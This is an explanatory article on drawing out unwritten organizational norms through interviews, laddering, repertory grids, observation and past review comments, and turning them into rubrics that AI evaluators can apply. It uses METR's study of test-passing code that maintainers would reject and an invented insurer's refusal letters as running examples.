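# Turning unwritten organizational norms into rubrics for AI evaluators

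## Unwritten norms, rubrics and AI evaluators

An unwritten norm is a standard that members of an organization use to judge work but have not recorded. For example, a newspaper's editors share a sense of how the paper should sound, and the maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes enter its code, know what they would reject. New staff usually learn such standards by having their work corrected, but an AI evaluator, a language model prompted or trained to judge work, has only its instructions and what it learned in training. Someone therefore has to draw the norm out of the norm holders (the people whose judgment counts as applying it), a process called elicitation, and put it into a form the model can use. This is usually a rubric, a written set of criteria with rules for scoring each one and combining the scores.

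### What tests accept and maintainers do not

Software allows an unusually direct comparison between written and unwritten standards, because both apply to the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a change. Automated tests grade the change, and nobody reads the code. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, one set of tests checks that the change fixes the problem, and another checks that everything else still works.

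For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers to review 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) written by five AI models. Two maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They worked in GitHub, as they do in ordinary review, and METR did not tell them where a change came from. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. In the main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

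The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A model can hardly be expected to beat that, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%. The test scores needed no correction because the human changes had all passed the automated tests. The corrected acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the correction. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the models' changes that pass the tests.

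The 68% matters as much as the gap. Maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and the merged human changes averaged about 90%. So when maintainers disagreed with the original decision to merge, it was usually over whether the change was finished, and seldom because they thought it was hopeless. METR attributes this to subjectivity in the last stage of review. A shift in a project's standards since the merge would produce the same figure, as would a difference between the maintainer who merged the change and the one who reread it.

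Not all of the gap comes from unwritten norms. Some rejected changes had functional errors that the tests missed, such as failing to solve the reported problem or breaking other code. Better tests would catch many of these. Other changes worked, but the maintainers found them verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards, some of which may well be written down. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which tends to shrink the gap because missing tests would be another reason to reject a change in normal review. The gap varied widely between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it is unclear how much of that project's gap reflects its norms rather than the reviewer's own strictness.

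METR cautions that the result does not show that models are incapable of acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise after feedback. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run beside a review, and they may have recognized some of the merged changes. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject whatever the tests reject. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise* that tests taken from merged changes can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR looked at failing changes for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. That sample was small and not random, though correcting for it hardly changed the results.

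METR's maintainers gave reasons because METR asked for them, but maintainers often give none in daily work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. The maintainers had closed most of them without comment or review, and in some other cases they said only that the change looked AI-generated.

### Three kinds of unwritten norm

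The work needed to recover a norm depends on why nobody has written it down. Research on tacit knowledge (knowledge that a person uses without stating it) has produced three explanations.

The simplest is that nobody asked. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. It is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*: people may be keeping a secret, or the holder may not realize what the other person needs to hear. Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out what a piece of software must do, has studied this case most closely. Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues built a framework for it, which Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, applied to 34 interviews between customers and an analyst. The framework asks of any piece of knowledge whether it is relevant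 to the project, whether the customer can express it, whether the customer has in fact articulated it, and whether it is accessible to the analyst, who must be able to reason or act on it. Knowledge can get stuck at any of these points, and the framework sorts the outcomes into four classes:

- A known known has passed successfully from customer to analyst.
- A known unknown has not, but the analyst suspects that the customer has it and can ask.
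- An unknown known is something the customer holds and the analyst has no idea exists.
- An unknown unknown has occurred to neither of them.

One of the customers, an art historian, wanted software for attributing paintings. The analyst asked whether his photographs were in .jpg or .tiff format, and learned that many of the important ones existed only on paper. The historian could have mentioned this at any time, but had not thought it relevant. In another interview, about a smart elevator, neither side raised safety certification. Filling that gap required another source, however willing the customer was to share what he knew.

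An interview may be enough if people can express the norm and are willing to. *Unknown Knowns* (2011) lists deliberate withholding for personal advantage, alongside innocent causes, as a reason knowledge goes unstated. An expert who suspects that the evaluator is a replacement has an obvious motive to withhold. The interviewer must also ask the right question. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, describe how this failed at DNV, which certifies ships. Developers rebuilding the ship surveyors' software had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested features with them every two or three months. The researchers then spent over 80 hours following surveyors at work and saw them telephone colleagues about difficult issues instead of using the chat function that developers had designed for this. They also found that surveyors simplified their job when they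 talked about it, and that in practice they relied on "gut feeling".

Gut feeling needs a different explanation, which is that people can show what they mean but cannot define it. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His best example is the face. Anyone can recognize an acquaintance at a glance, yet almost any description of that person fits millions of others. British police at the time had 550 slides of facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the features while attending to the whole face, and that a feature looks different once we isolate it. For the same reason, medical students learn symptoms from a textbook but learn to diagnose at the bedside. He argued that a definition must ultimately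 point to examples, and that the learner has to work out unaided what those examples show.

Much professional taste is tacit knowledge. *Demystifying Tacit Knowledge in Graphic Design* (Son, Choi and colleagues, 2024) collected 123 instances of it from ten experienced designers, including judging whether a margin is visually comfortable and adapting a design to a brand's identity. The designers could name the judgment, but "visually comfortable" isn't enough for someone else to know where to put the margin. Pressing for fuller explanations may even mislead, since people can do something well while holding what Polanyi calls an "entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how they do it. Their verdicts are then better evidence than their explanations. The practical course is to have norm holders judge many pieces of work, look for criteria that account for their verdicts, and keep some of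 the judged examples next to the criteria. Polanyi held that taking a whole apart in this way deepens our understanding of it, so long as we put it together again afterwards.

The third explanation is that the norm exists only in the practice of a group. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. He argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable, because the community of people who bake and eat bread settles that. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, stresses that such knowledge is located in society, not in any one person. A single norm holder can therefore report only part of the norm, and the report goes out of date. METR notes that its own standard may also go out of date, because maintainers may change what they accept as AI agents write more of the code.

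Collins doubts that anyone can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that somebody may yet find a way. This doubt is less of a problem for an organization than for a sociologist, because an organization needs only a record of current verdicts that is good enough for one type of work, not a theory of how its standards arise. The record can be good enough even if some of the norm is lost in the writing. The organization has to consult several norm holders to get that record, and go back to them as the practice changes.

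These explanations do not exactly match Collins's classification. Between relational and collective knowledge he places somatic knowledge, which belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle, whereas an editor's ear for tone is more like Polanyi's example of recognizing faces. But Collins also observes that the kinds usually occur together and that they all feel the same to a person who lacks the knowledge, and both points apply here. Suppose a senior editor at an insurer checks letters that refuse a claim. If asked, she might say at once that a letter to a bereaved customer must never open with the policy number. She might also sort fifty letters into cold and warm without being able to say what the cold ones share. How much informality the company tolerates this year depends on what her colleagues let through. All of this belongs to one norm, "how our letters should sound". Since its parts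 look alike to an outsider, it makes sense to begin by asking the editor, which takes little effort, and then to use examples and colleagues for what she can't explain.

### What a rubric contains and what the evaluator does with it

Rubrics come from educational assessment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics used with language models, defines a rubric by four properties. The criteria are explicit and in natural language; how they relate to each other is stated; they divide the judgment into independent units; and different judges can check each unit and reach the same result. The survey also distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric grades several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

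An atomic rubric for the insurer's refusal letters might look like this:

| Criterion | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the letter name the policy clause behind the refusal? | Continue | Reject the letter |
| Does the letter explain how to appeal? | Continue | Reject the letter |
| Does the first paragraph state the decision? | 2 points | 0 points |
| Does the letter acknowledge the customer's loss before it mentions money? | 1 point | 0 points |
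| Does the letter avoid terms that only insurers use? | 1 point | 0 points |

Each row is a criterion, an item that the judge decides separately from the others. The top two are blockers, which means a letter that fails either one is rejected regardless of its other results. The other three carry weights, and the company sets a threshold, such as three points out of four. "Is the letter clear and sympathetic?" would be a composite criterion, one that combines several questions. If a letter is clear but unsympathetic, neither yes nor no is the right answer.

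The AI evaluator receives a prompt containing instructions, the rubric, the letter, and any material the criteria depend on, in this case the policy and the claim file. Without these, the model could check that the letter names a clause but not that it names the right one. The prompt may also include letters that the editors have already judged. The model returns a verdict on each criterion, often with a short reason and the passage it relied on. An ordinary program can then apply the blockers and add up the points, so the company can change a weight without rerunning the model. A letter full of jargon still scores three and passes if it clears both blockers, states the decision at once and acknowledges the loss. If the editors would have rejected that letter, the model may have misjudged a criterion, or the rubric may lack one.

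### Measuring agreement

To find out how often that happens, the company needs a gold set, which is a collection of letters that norm holders have labelled, and a measure of how well two sets of verdicts match. It should begin by comparing the editors with one another, because an evaluator cannot consistently agree with people who disagree among themselves. The simple percentage of matching verdicts overstates agreement, since two editors who pass most letters will often match by chance.

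Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose two editors judge the same 100 letters. Both pass 60, both fail 20, and each passes 10 that the other fails, so each passes 70 and they agree on 80. By chance they would both pass a letter with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Although the editors agree on 80% of the letters, their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

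The result depends heavily on how many letters the editors pass. If each passed 90 of the 100 and they never failed the same letter, they would still agree on 80. Chance agreement would then be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11. The purpose of the exercise is to find the bad letters, and the editors would not agree on any of them. Kappa is also useful only when both sides' verdicts vary. It could not have improved on METR's 68%, because the projects had merged all 47 of the human changes. When one side accepts everything, expected agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero whatever the other side does.

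Krippendorff's alpha instead equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two judges, missing verdicts, and graded scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones.

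## Interviewing the people who hold the norm

A company needs criteria before it can measure how consistently people apply its norm, and the quickest way to get them is to interview the people who hold the norm. Interviewers can use techniques from requirements engineering with little change, asking what makes a piece of work acceptable instead of what a program should do.

### Why direct questions fail

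Suppose an analyst at the insurer asks the senior editor what makes a good refusal letter, and she says it should be clear, warm and professional. Her colleagues would agree, but an AI evaluator could do little with this answer because it would have to use its own interpretation of "warm".

In *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, Goguen and Linde assessed the common methods by how well they deal with the social side of work. Easterbrook's lecture slides, *Elicitation Techniques* (2004), list interview pitfalls adapted from Goguen and Linde. People can't answer some questions because they can do the thing but not describe it. Other questions draw a rationalization, a reason constructed afterwards that may have played no part in the decision. An interview also takes people out of the setting where they work. The editor, in a meeting room with no letter in front of her, describes letters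 in general. Goguen and Linde saw more promise in studying people's conversations and interactions at work, though requirements engineers had hardly tried this at the time.

People also leave out what they assume the listener already knows. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements elicitation*, reviewed the field using common ground theory, which concerns the knowledge speakers assume they share. An editor whose colleagues would never open a condolence letter with a policy number has had no reason to mention that rule in years. An analyst from another department doesn't share that knowledge, but neither the editor nor the analyst can tell where their shared knowledge ends.

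*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that experts become less aware of their own thinking as they grow more skilled, and that an interview yields only what comes to mind at the time. The educational psychologist Richard Clark and his colleagues have found that experts describing a procedure leave out many of the decisions they make while carrying it out. These omissions are a particular problem for a rubric because a description can sound complete without them.

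Interviewing assumes that the expert wants to help. *Knowledge elicitation techniques in a knowledge management context* criticizes the usual methods for idealistic assumptions about how the owners of knowledge behave. An expert may have reasons to hold back, so it helps to settle the terms before the first session. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026), a proposal for preserving the knowledge of retiring energy specialists, would have each expert consent in writing to what the company records, how it will use the material, who may consult it and for how long.

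The analyst cannot ask directly about unknown unknowns, but an unfamiliar case may bring them up, such as a complaint that went to the regulator or a letter from a branch with different habits. People also talk more concretely about things in front of them. For both reasons, the analyst should bring real letters to every session: some that the editors approved, some they rejected and some they argued about.

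### Interviews and laddering

An open interview begins with a broad question and follows the answers. It suits an analyst who does not yet know the vocabulary. For example, the analyst may learn only by listening that editors call a letter "bald" when it gives a decision without a reason. In a structured interview, the analyst asks every norm holder the same prepared questions and can then see what one mentions and another omits. Shen and colleagues note that an open interview may miss important topics, while a structured one can exclude new ideas.

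The prepared questions should be about events rather than qualities. The analyst might ask the editor, "What was the last letter you sent back?" instead of asking what warmth is. She might reply that on Tuesday she returned one that thanked a widow for choosing the company. If the analyst asks what new writers get wrong, she may say that they apologize in every paragraph. It is also useful to ask what would make her reject a letter before reaching the end, and which of her own rules she breaks. The question about broken rules often reveals an exception, which an evaluator needs as much as the rule.

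In laddering, the analyst builds a hierarchy around a single answer, moving up by asking why something matters, down by asking how one could tell, and sideways by asking what else would serve the same purpose. Suppose the editor says a letter should be warm. The analyst asks how to tell from the page, and the editor says the letter mentions the death before it mentions money. When the analyst asks why that matters, the editor explains that people read the first few lines and ring in tears. The analyst then asks whether it would matter in a letter to the family's solicitor, and the editor says no, because he wants the decision first.

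The lower rung gives the evaluator something to look for. The upper rung explains the criterion, which makes its limits easier to find. For example, a solicitor is unlikely to ring in tears, so letters to solicitors need a different opening. The analyst should not ask why too many times, because after three or four whys most answers come down to trust, reputation or good service, and no longer separate one letter from another. Repeated whys also encourage the rationalizations that Easterbrook warns about, so the reasons are best treated as explanations to check against actual letters.

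The analyst should ask about any word he cannot quite interpret. Ferrari and colleagues regard ambiguity as a possible sign of tacit knowledge, since the speaker may be relying on something the listener doesn't know. Suppose the editor says that a letter must not sound defensive. The analyst is unsure what she means but is too polite to ask, so he writes down that the letter should avoid legal language. If he had asked for an example, she would have shown him a friendly letter, free of legal terms, that spends two paragraphs on how carefully the company handled the claim. That letter would meet his criterion, which looks clear on paper but is wrong.

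### Repertory grids and card sorting

Some norm holders cannot answer "How could I tell?" but can easily see that two letters differ. The repertory grid, which comes from the psychologist George Kelly's work on how people interpret their world, starts from such differences. The analyst picks perhaps six to twelve letters, lays out three and asks how two of them are alike but differ from the third. The editor might say, "These two talk to the customer. That one could have gone to anybody." The analyst writes down both ends of the contrast in the editor's words, then lays out another three. When new contrasts stop coming, the editor rates every letter on each contrast and adds an overall verdict.

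The following invented grid uses ratings from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 means that the description before the slash fits well.

| Contrast | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would send as it is / would rewrite | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Talks to this customer / could go to anybody | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Short / long | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Apologizes repeatedly / apologizes once at most | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

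To see which contrasts go with the verdict, the analyst adds up the differences between each row and the first. For "talks to this customer" the total is 2 out of a possible 24, so the two rows nearly match. The total for apologies is 17, which looks like no relation, but it drops to 1 when the analyst reverses the scale by subtracting each rating from 6. This editor dislikes letters that keep apologizing, although she might well have listed an apology among the marks of a warm letter. Length seems to matter little to her, since its total is 13, or 9 with the scale reversed.

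Six letters are far too few to establish any of this. A contrast may match the verdict by accident, or because the bad letters happen to share some harmless feature. The grid supplies candidate contrasts and the words for them, and the analyst then has to test them on letters the editor has not yet seen.

Card sorting is quicker and works with more material. The editor sorts thirty letters into piles on any basis she likes, names the piles and explains the basis. Then she shuffles the letters and sorts them again on a different basis. She might first sort by type of claim, which doesn't help here, and then separate letters that "close the door" from letters that "leave it open". The analyst asks what would move a letter from one pile to the other, and she says, "Tell them what new evidence would change our mind." Letters that she moves back and forth are worth setting aside, because they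 probably lie near the boundary of the criterion.

Neither card sorting nor repertory grids reveal every contrast people draw. *Estudio empírico de la percepción sobre técnicas de educción de requisitos software* (2022) used both to study how requirements engineers saw twelve elicitation techniques, and the two methods produced views that agreed only in part. A contrast that appears under both methods is a safer starting point, but one that appears under only one may also be real.

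### Watching people work

A study of DNV ship surveyors shows what interviewers can learn by also watching people work. Sporsem and colleagues interviewed three surveyors, four developers and two managers, and separately shadowed seven surveyors on board ships and in the car between ports. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check every light certified for explosive atmospheres. No checklist had prompted him, and he went on to find numerous other problems. When the researchers asked why he had started with the lights, he could cite only experience, things he had noticed on the way in and a gut feeling. But the researchers could identify some of the clues by watching surveyors work: how fresh the paint is, how tidy the deck is, what state the lights are in and whether the captain and crew seem under stress.

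These clues are much more useful than "gut feeling", but interviewers should not copy them into a rubric. A surveyor uses them to decide where to look, and does not fail a ship for an untidy deck. Similarly, an editor may slow down when a letter opens with a long sentence, having learned that such letters often hide a weak reason for refusal, but only the weak reason is a fault. Anyone who watches an expert should ask whether each thing the expert notices is grounds for rejection or only for suspicion.

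Observation also shows what information people use to make a judgment. The surveyors spent much of their time talking to the crew, but regarded this as irrelevant to the developers. Their most useful reasoning came in telephone calls about difficult issues, and it never reached the system. If the insurer's editor calls the claims handler before approving certain letters, an evaluator that receives only the letter lacks part of her evidence. The company must then add the handler's information to the file or have a person judge that criterion.

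Shadowing takes time, people may behave differently when someone is watching, and a quiet morning may contain no hard cases. Sporsem and colleagues nevertheless concluded that even a few days were worthwhile. They did not compare shadowing with the same number of hours of better interviews, and DNV helped fund the work, so their report is stronger evidence of what shadowing can uncover than of whether it is the most efficient method. They checked their findings with surveyors and managers in a workshop. An analyst should do the same, since an observer can easily misread a habit.

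Thinking aloud, which researchers also call protocol analysis, is an easier way to study the work directly. The editor says what she is thinking as she edits a letter she hasn't seen before, and the analyst says little more than "Keep talking." A recording might run: "Fine, fine. 'As per our records.' No. Who's 'our'? She doesn't care about our records. Right, where's the reason? Third paragraph. Too late." In under a minute, the editor has suggested two possible criteria, one about phrases that refer to the company's own systems and another about where the letter gives its reason. The analyst should save his questions until she has finished, because asking people for reasons can change their judgment. If she corrects something without comment, he can ask afterwards what she saw.

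Similarly, Son and colleagues recommend that graphic design software track what a designer does and let the designer add the reasons for particular actions. Each note then stays attached to a specific change, such as a wider margin on one poster.

### Reconstructing a difficult decision

The cases that matter most may be too rare to turn up while anyone is watching. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, know and decide during a task, and one of them, the critical decision method, deals with past incidents. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it through work with fire commanders. The interviewer asks for an incident in which the expert's skill made a difference, and goes over it several times:

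1. The expert tells the story without interruption.
2. Together they draw up a timeline and mark each point at which the expert made a decision or saw the situation differently.
3. The interviewer returns to those points and asks what the expert noticed, what else seemed possible and what a less experienced person might have done.
4. Finally the interviewer changes a fact and asks whether the decision would change too.

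The editor might recall a letter that followed every rule but that she stopped anyway. On the timeline, she read it once, rang the claims handler and then rewrote it. The interviewer asks, "What had you noticed before you rang?" She answers, "He died two days after the cover ended." "Would a new editor have stopped there?" "No, they'd check that the clause was right, and it was." "And if the cover had ended a year earlier?" "I'd have signed it." The problem was that the letter gave no dates, although the refusal depended on a two-day gap. A candidate criterion is that when a narrow margin decides the claim, the letter must state the margin and show how the company calculated it.

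The last pass contributes most to turning a story into a criterion. Without the question about the year, the analyst might have concluded that every refusal letter needs a calculation. The method's weakness is that it relies on memory, and people tidy up old stories when they retell them. The original letter, the edited version and any emails from that day should be available during the interview.

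### How the techniques compare

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments on these methods and concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) selected 26 publications from 564. The 26 contained 30 studies of 43 techniques, which measured 50 different outcomes and produced about 100 separate results. From these results, the review drew 17 findings about interviews, laddering, sorting and thinking aloud.

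*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, by Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, added nine publications with 13 further studies and confirmed the earlier ranking. Interviews came first and laddering was almost as good, while sorting and thinking aloud did worse. Laddering drew out fuller information than sorting but was harder to apply than an open interview. Session and transcription times did not differ consistently.

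The evidence for this ranking is limited. The experiments differed so much, and reported so few of the necessary statistics, that the reviewers could not combine them in a meta-analysis and used something close to vote counting. They sometimes had to treat two differently named techniques as the same. Only three of the nine new publications contributed to the updated findings, and two of those were about how consumers describe products, one of them in a wood science journal. The top techniques also ranked highly largely because they yielded more information, or more complete information. A rubric needs information that predicts the norm holders' verdicts, and an interview that yields forty statements may include only five that do.

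In the update, an experiment whose informants had little experience tended to find no difference between techniques where other experiments did find one. This is only one experiment, but if the pattern holds more widely, the choice of technique matters most when interviewing the senior people a company would want to consult.

Particularly little evidence supports structured interviews over open ones. Carrizo, Dieste and López, in *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, examined five laboratory experiments, including one of their own, and collected 24 limitations that the experimenters had acknowledged. Eleven concerned the participants, including their experience, their motivation and the fact that some were playing a role. A student acting as a customer has no long-standing habits to forget to mention, so these experiments may miss the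 difficulty that makes unwritten norms hard to elicit. Structured interviews still have a practical advantage, because an analyst who asks four editors the same questions can compare their answers.

Hickey and Davis, in *Elicitation Technique Selection*, report that less experienced analysts often choose a technique because they know no other or because it worked last time. Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo, in *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection*, tried to correct this with a framework that matches techniques to circumstances such as the interviewer, the informant and the problem. In their evaluation, the framework led to a wider choice of techniques and helped capture more information. However, many of its ratings are based on the researchers' own experience rather than experiments.

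Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 experienced practitioners at 12 Swedish IT companies for *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*. Meetings, workshops and other group methods were the most popular, except in small projects, and most practitioners combined several techniques. They still had trouble understanding what stakeholders needed and which needs came first, and requirements kept changing. The interviews show which techniques practitioners use, but not which work best. DNV's own workshop had left its developers with assumptions they could not test.

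Another drawback of discussing a norm in a group is that people can agree on a phrase without finding out that they apply it differently. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* describes workshops with experts, followed by a questionnaire, in which the researchers had to change their procedure because terms caused problems and the experts agreed on only part of the matter. The work produced a partial model. For a rubric, it seems better to interview norm holders separately first and bring them together once there are specific letters to argue about.

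### Language models as interview assistants

An interviewer has to listen, remember what is left to cover and think of the next question at the same time. Language models can do some of this work. Shen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could write follow-up questions, using 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Given only the conversation so far, the model wrote questions that online raters judged about as relevant, clear and informative as those the human interviewers had asked.

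In another test, the researchers told the model which mistake to avoid, using a list of 14 common ones they had compiled from the literature. These included leaving unclear words unexplained, failing to draw out tacit knowledge and using jargon. A human analyst who knew the list wrote competing questions. Raters preferred the model's question in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). So telling the model specifically what to probe for seems to help more than just asking it for a good question.

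The model's failures are more relevant to norms. When it had to avoid all 14 mistakes at once, only one of its 30 questions succeeded by its own grading, though 28 avoided at least 11. It was worst at looking for alternatives, which it did in about 27% of cases. The analyst judged that none of the 30 questions sampled from the human interviews did this. The standard is severe, since many good questions have another purpose. But a criterion taken from an interview that never looks for alternatives is likely to be too narrow. If the editor praises a letter for opening with condolences, somebody has to ask what other openings she would have accepted. Otherwise the evaluator may reject every letter that shows sympathy in a different way.

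The raters judged questions on a screen, and nobody asked an interviewee the model's questions. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) tested a model in live interviews. In 21 interviews, interviewers without training had a script written by GPT-5 mini, a display of the topics covered so far and a button for suggested follow-up questions. In another 22, interviewers with about an hour of classroom training and two instructional videos wrote their own scripts and had no help. All the interviews were about consumer apps.

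| Average per interview | With AI assistance | With training only |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer turns | 54.5 | 32.1 |
| Follow-up questions | 33.7 | 16.3 |
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Goals found per turn of the transcript | 0.98 | 1.27 |

The assisted interviews went deeper into fewer topics. They produced more detailed requirements in total, but they were much longer and yielded less per turn. Some of the difference comes from the scripts, since the model had grouped about the same number of questions under half as many topics. The AI scripts scored 92.8 out of 100 for quality, compared with 74.8 for the other group's scripts, but the score is little guide to what they would uncover because it measured compliance with rules like those in the model's prompt. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the training,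 because each group had only one of them.

The interviewers valued the topic display most, with 86% finding it useful. Fewer than half found the suggested questions useful, and the interviewers used only 28 of 140 word for word. Half found the interface distracting. A company could probably get much of the benefit by giving its analyst a visible checklist of topics and having a model check the transcript for unclear words, contradictions and missing alternatives before a second session.

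In the experiment, Singhal and colleagues removed topics unfamiliar to the interviewer to keep the questions answerable. This would be a poor choice for unwritten norms. An analyst who wants to learn an editor's standards should spend more time on unfamiliar topics, because that is where the unknown knowns are. The models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini and may well write better questions, but somebody still has to choose the topics.

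Cervera proposes a larger role for models. Experts would give structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, thinking aloud about real or simulated problems, and a model would extract decision criteria, signs of trouble and other items from the transcripts. Each expert would check the items before they entered a database. Cervera reports no results yet, but the expert review is worth adopting anyway, because a model summarizing an interview can easily turn a hesitant remark into a firm rule.

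### Choosing a technique

The evidence supports starting with a structured interview that uses laddering, mainly because it requires few resources and no other method has clearly outperformed it. The next step depends on where interviewees can no longer answer.

| What the norm is like | Technique | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People can state it, but nobody has asked | Structured interview | Never open with the policy number |
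| People state it in general words | Laddering | "Warm" |
| People see the difference but cannot name it | Repertory grid or card sorting | Letters that "close the door" |
| People apply it quickly and by habit | Thinking aloud | The reason comes too late |
| The judgment relies on more than the text | Watching people work | The call to the claims handler |
| It matters only in rare, difficult cases | Critical decision method | The two-day gap in cover |

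For one type of document, an analyst might proceed as follows:

1. Collect about thirty real pieces of work, including rejected and disputed ones, and set ten aside.
2. Interview each norm holder alone with the same questions, and ladder every general word down to something visible on the page.
3. Use the technique from the table wherever a norm holder says "You just know."
4. Write each candidate criterion in the norm holder's own words, with a piece that meets it, a piece that fails it and any exceptions.
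5. Read the criteria back to each norm holder within a few days and correct them.
6. Apply them to the ten pieces, have the norm holders judge the same pieces without seeing the results, and go through every mismatch with them.

After the last step, the analyst usually has to return to the second. The last step also exposes slogans, which are statements that everyone endorses but that don't help decide any case. "Our letters treat customers with respect" is a slogan because no insurer would say the opposite and a competitor could adopt the sentence unchanged. Other signs of a slogan appear during the interview. The norm holder may be unable to recall a letter that broke the rule or to think of an exception to it. The wording may match the company's brand guide. Several editors may immediately give the same answer but then sort the same letters into different piles.

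A slogan is still a reasonable place to begin laddering. If the analyst asks the editor for a letter that was polite but disrespectful, the editor may produce one that explains percentages to a retired accountant. The analyst can then ask what the writer should have looked up first, and whether the evaluator will have that information.

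## Recovering criteria from past comments, edits and decisions

Interviews take up norm holders' time and miss much of what they do by habit, but an organization that reviews work has usually kept some record of its reviews. The insurer's editors have marked up letters for years, and those letters show what they objected to in real cases. Some records explain more than others. A comment identifies a problem and where it occurs. An edit shows what the editor wanted instead, but not why, and a decision to send or reject a letter gives only the verdict. Other records, such as clinicians' complaints and people's choices between two drafts, can serve the same purpose.

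### Learning a rubric from comments

An analyst could read a few hundred of the editors' comments and sort them into criteria by hand. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, give this work to language models and check the result by prediction. If a rubric captures what a reviewer cares about, a model that has the rubric should be able to anticipate the reviewer's comments on a new document. The researchers, most of them at the company Sakana AI, put about 60% of the documents in a training set and divided the rest between validation and test sets. The method then runs in a loop:

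1. A model reads the training documents with their comments and writes a first rubric.
2. Given the rubric and a passage on which the reviewer commented, a model writes the comment it expects and lists the criteria it used.
3. A model acting as judge compares this with the real comment. It gives a score from 0 to 10 for whether both raise the same concern at the same level of detail, and explains the score.
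4. A model revises the rubric. It sees each miss together with the criteria that led to it, so it can narrow a criterion that it applied in the wrong place, split one that is too broad, add a missing one or merge duplicates.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the researchers keep the version that did best on the validation documents and try it on the test documents.

Each criterion has at least four parts. One of the tasks used a reviewer's comments on students' research proposals, and a criterion from it looks like this in summary:

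| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| When the criterion applies | A specific claim, statistic or mention of existing research has no citation |
| What to point out | The missing reference |
| Where it stops | Not for general introductory statements or unclear phrasing |
| Real examples | A claim about surgeons using Microsoft HoloLens, with the comment "Citation needed!" |

People most often leave out the third part when they write criteria by hand. The prompt elicits it with two questions: what else could the reviewer have criticized in the same passage, and why did the reviewer choose this point instead? Because the criteria quote some of the training comments as examples, only the held-back documents can be used to test whether the rubric works on anything new.

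The table below gives the average scores over all nine tasks, and separately for the two tasks whose comments came from real reviewers.

| What the model had | Nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 | 3.05 | 8.39 |
| First rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 |
| Rubric after full refinement | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 |

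Most of the improvement came from the first rubric, and ten rounds of refinement added only 0.27 points on average. A company could reasonably start with a single pass and have an editor correct the result.

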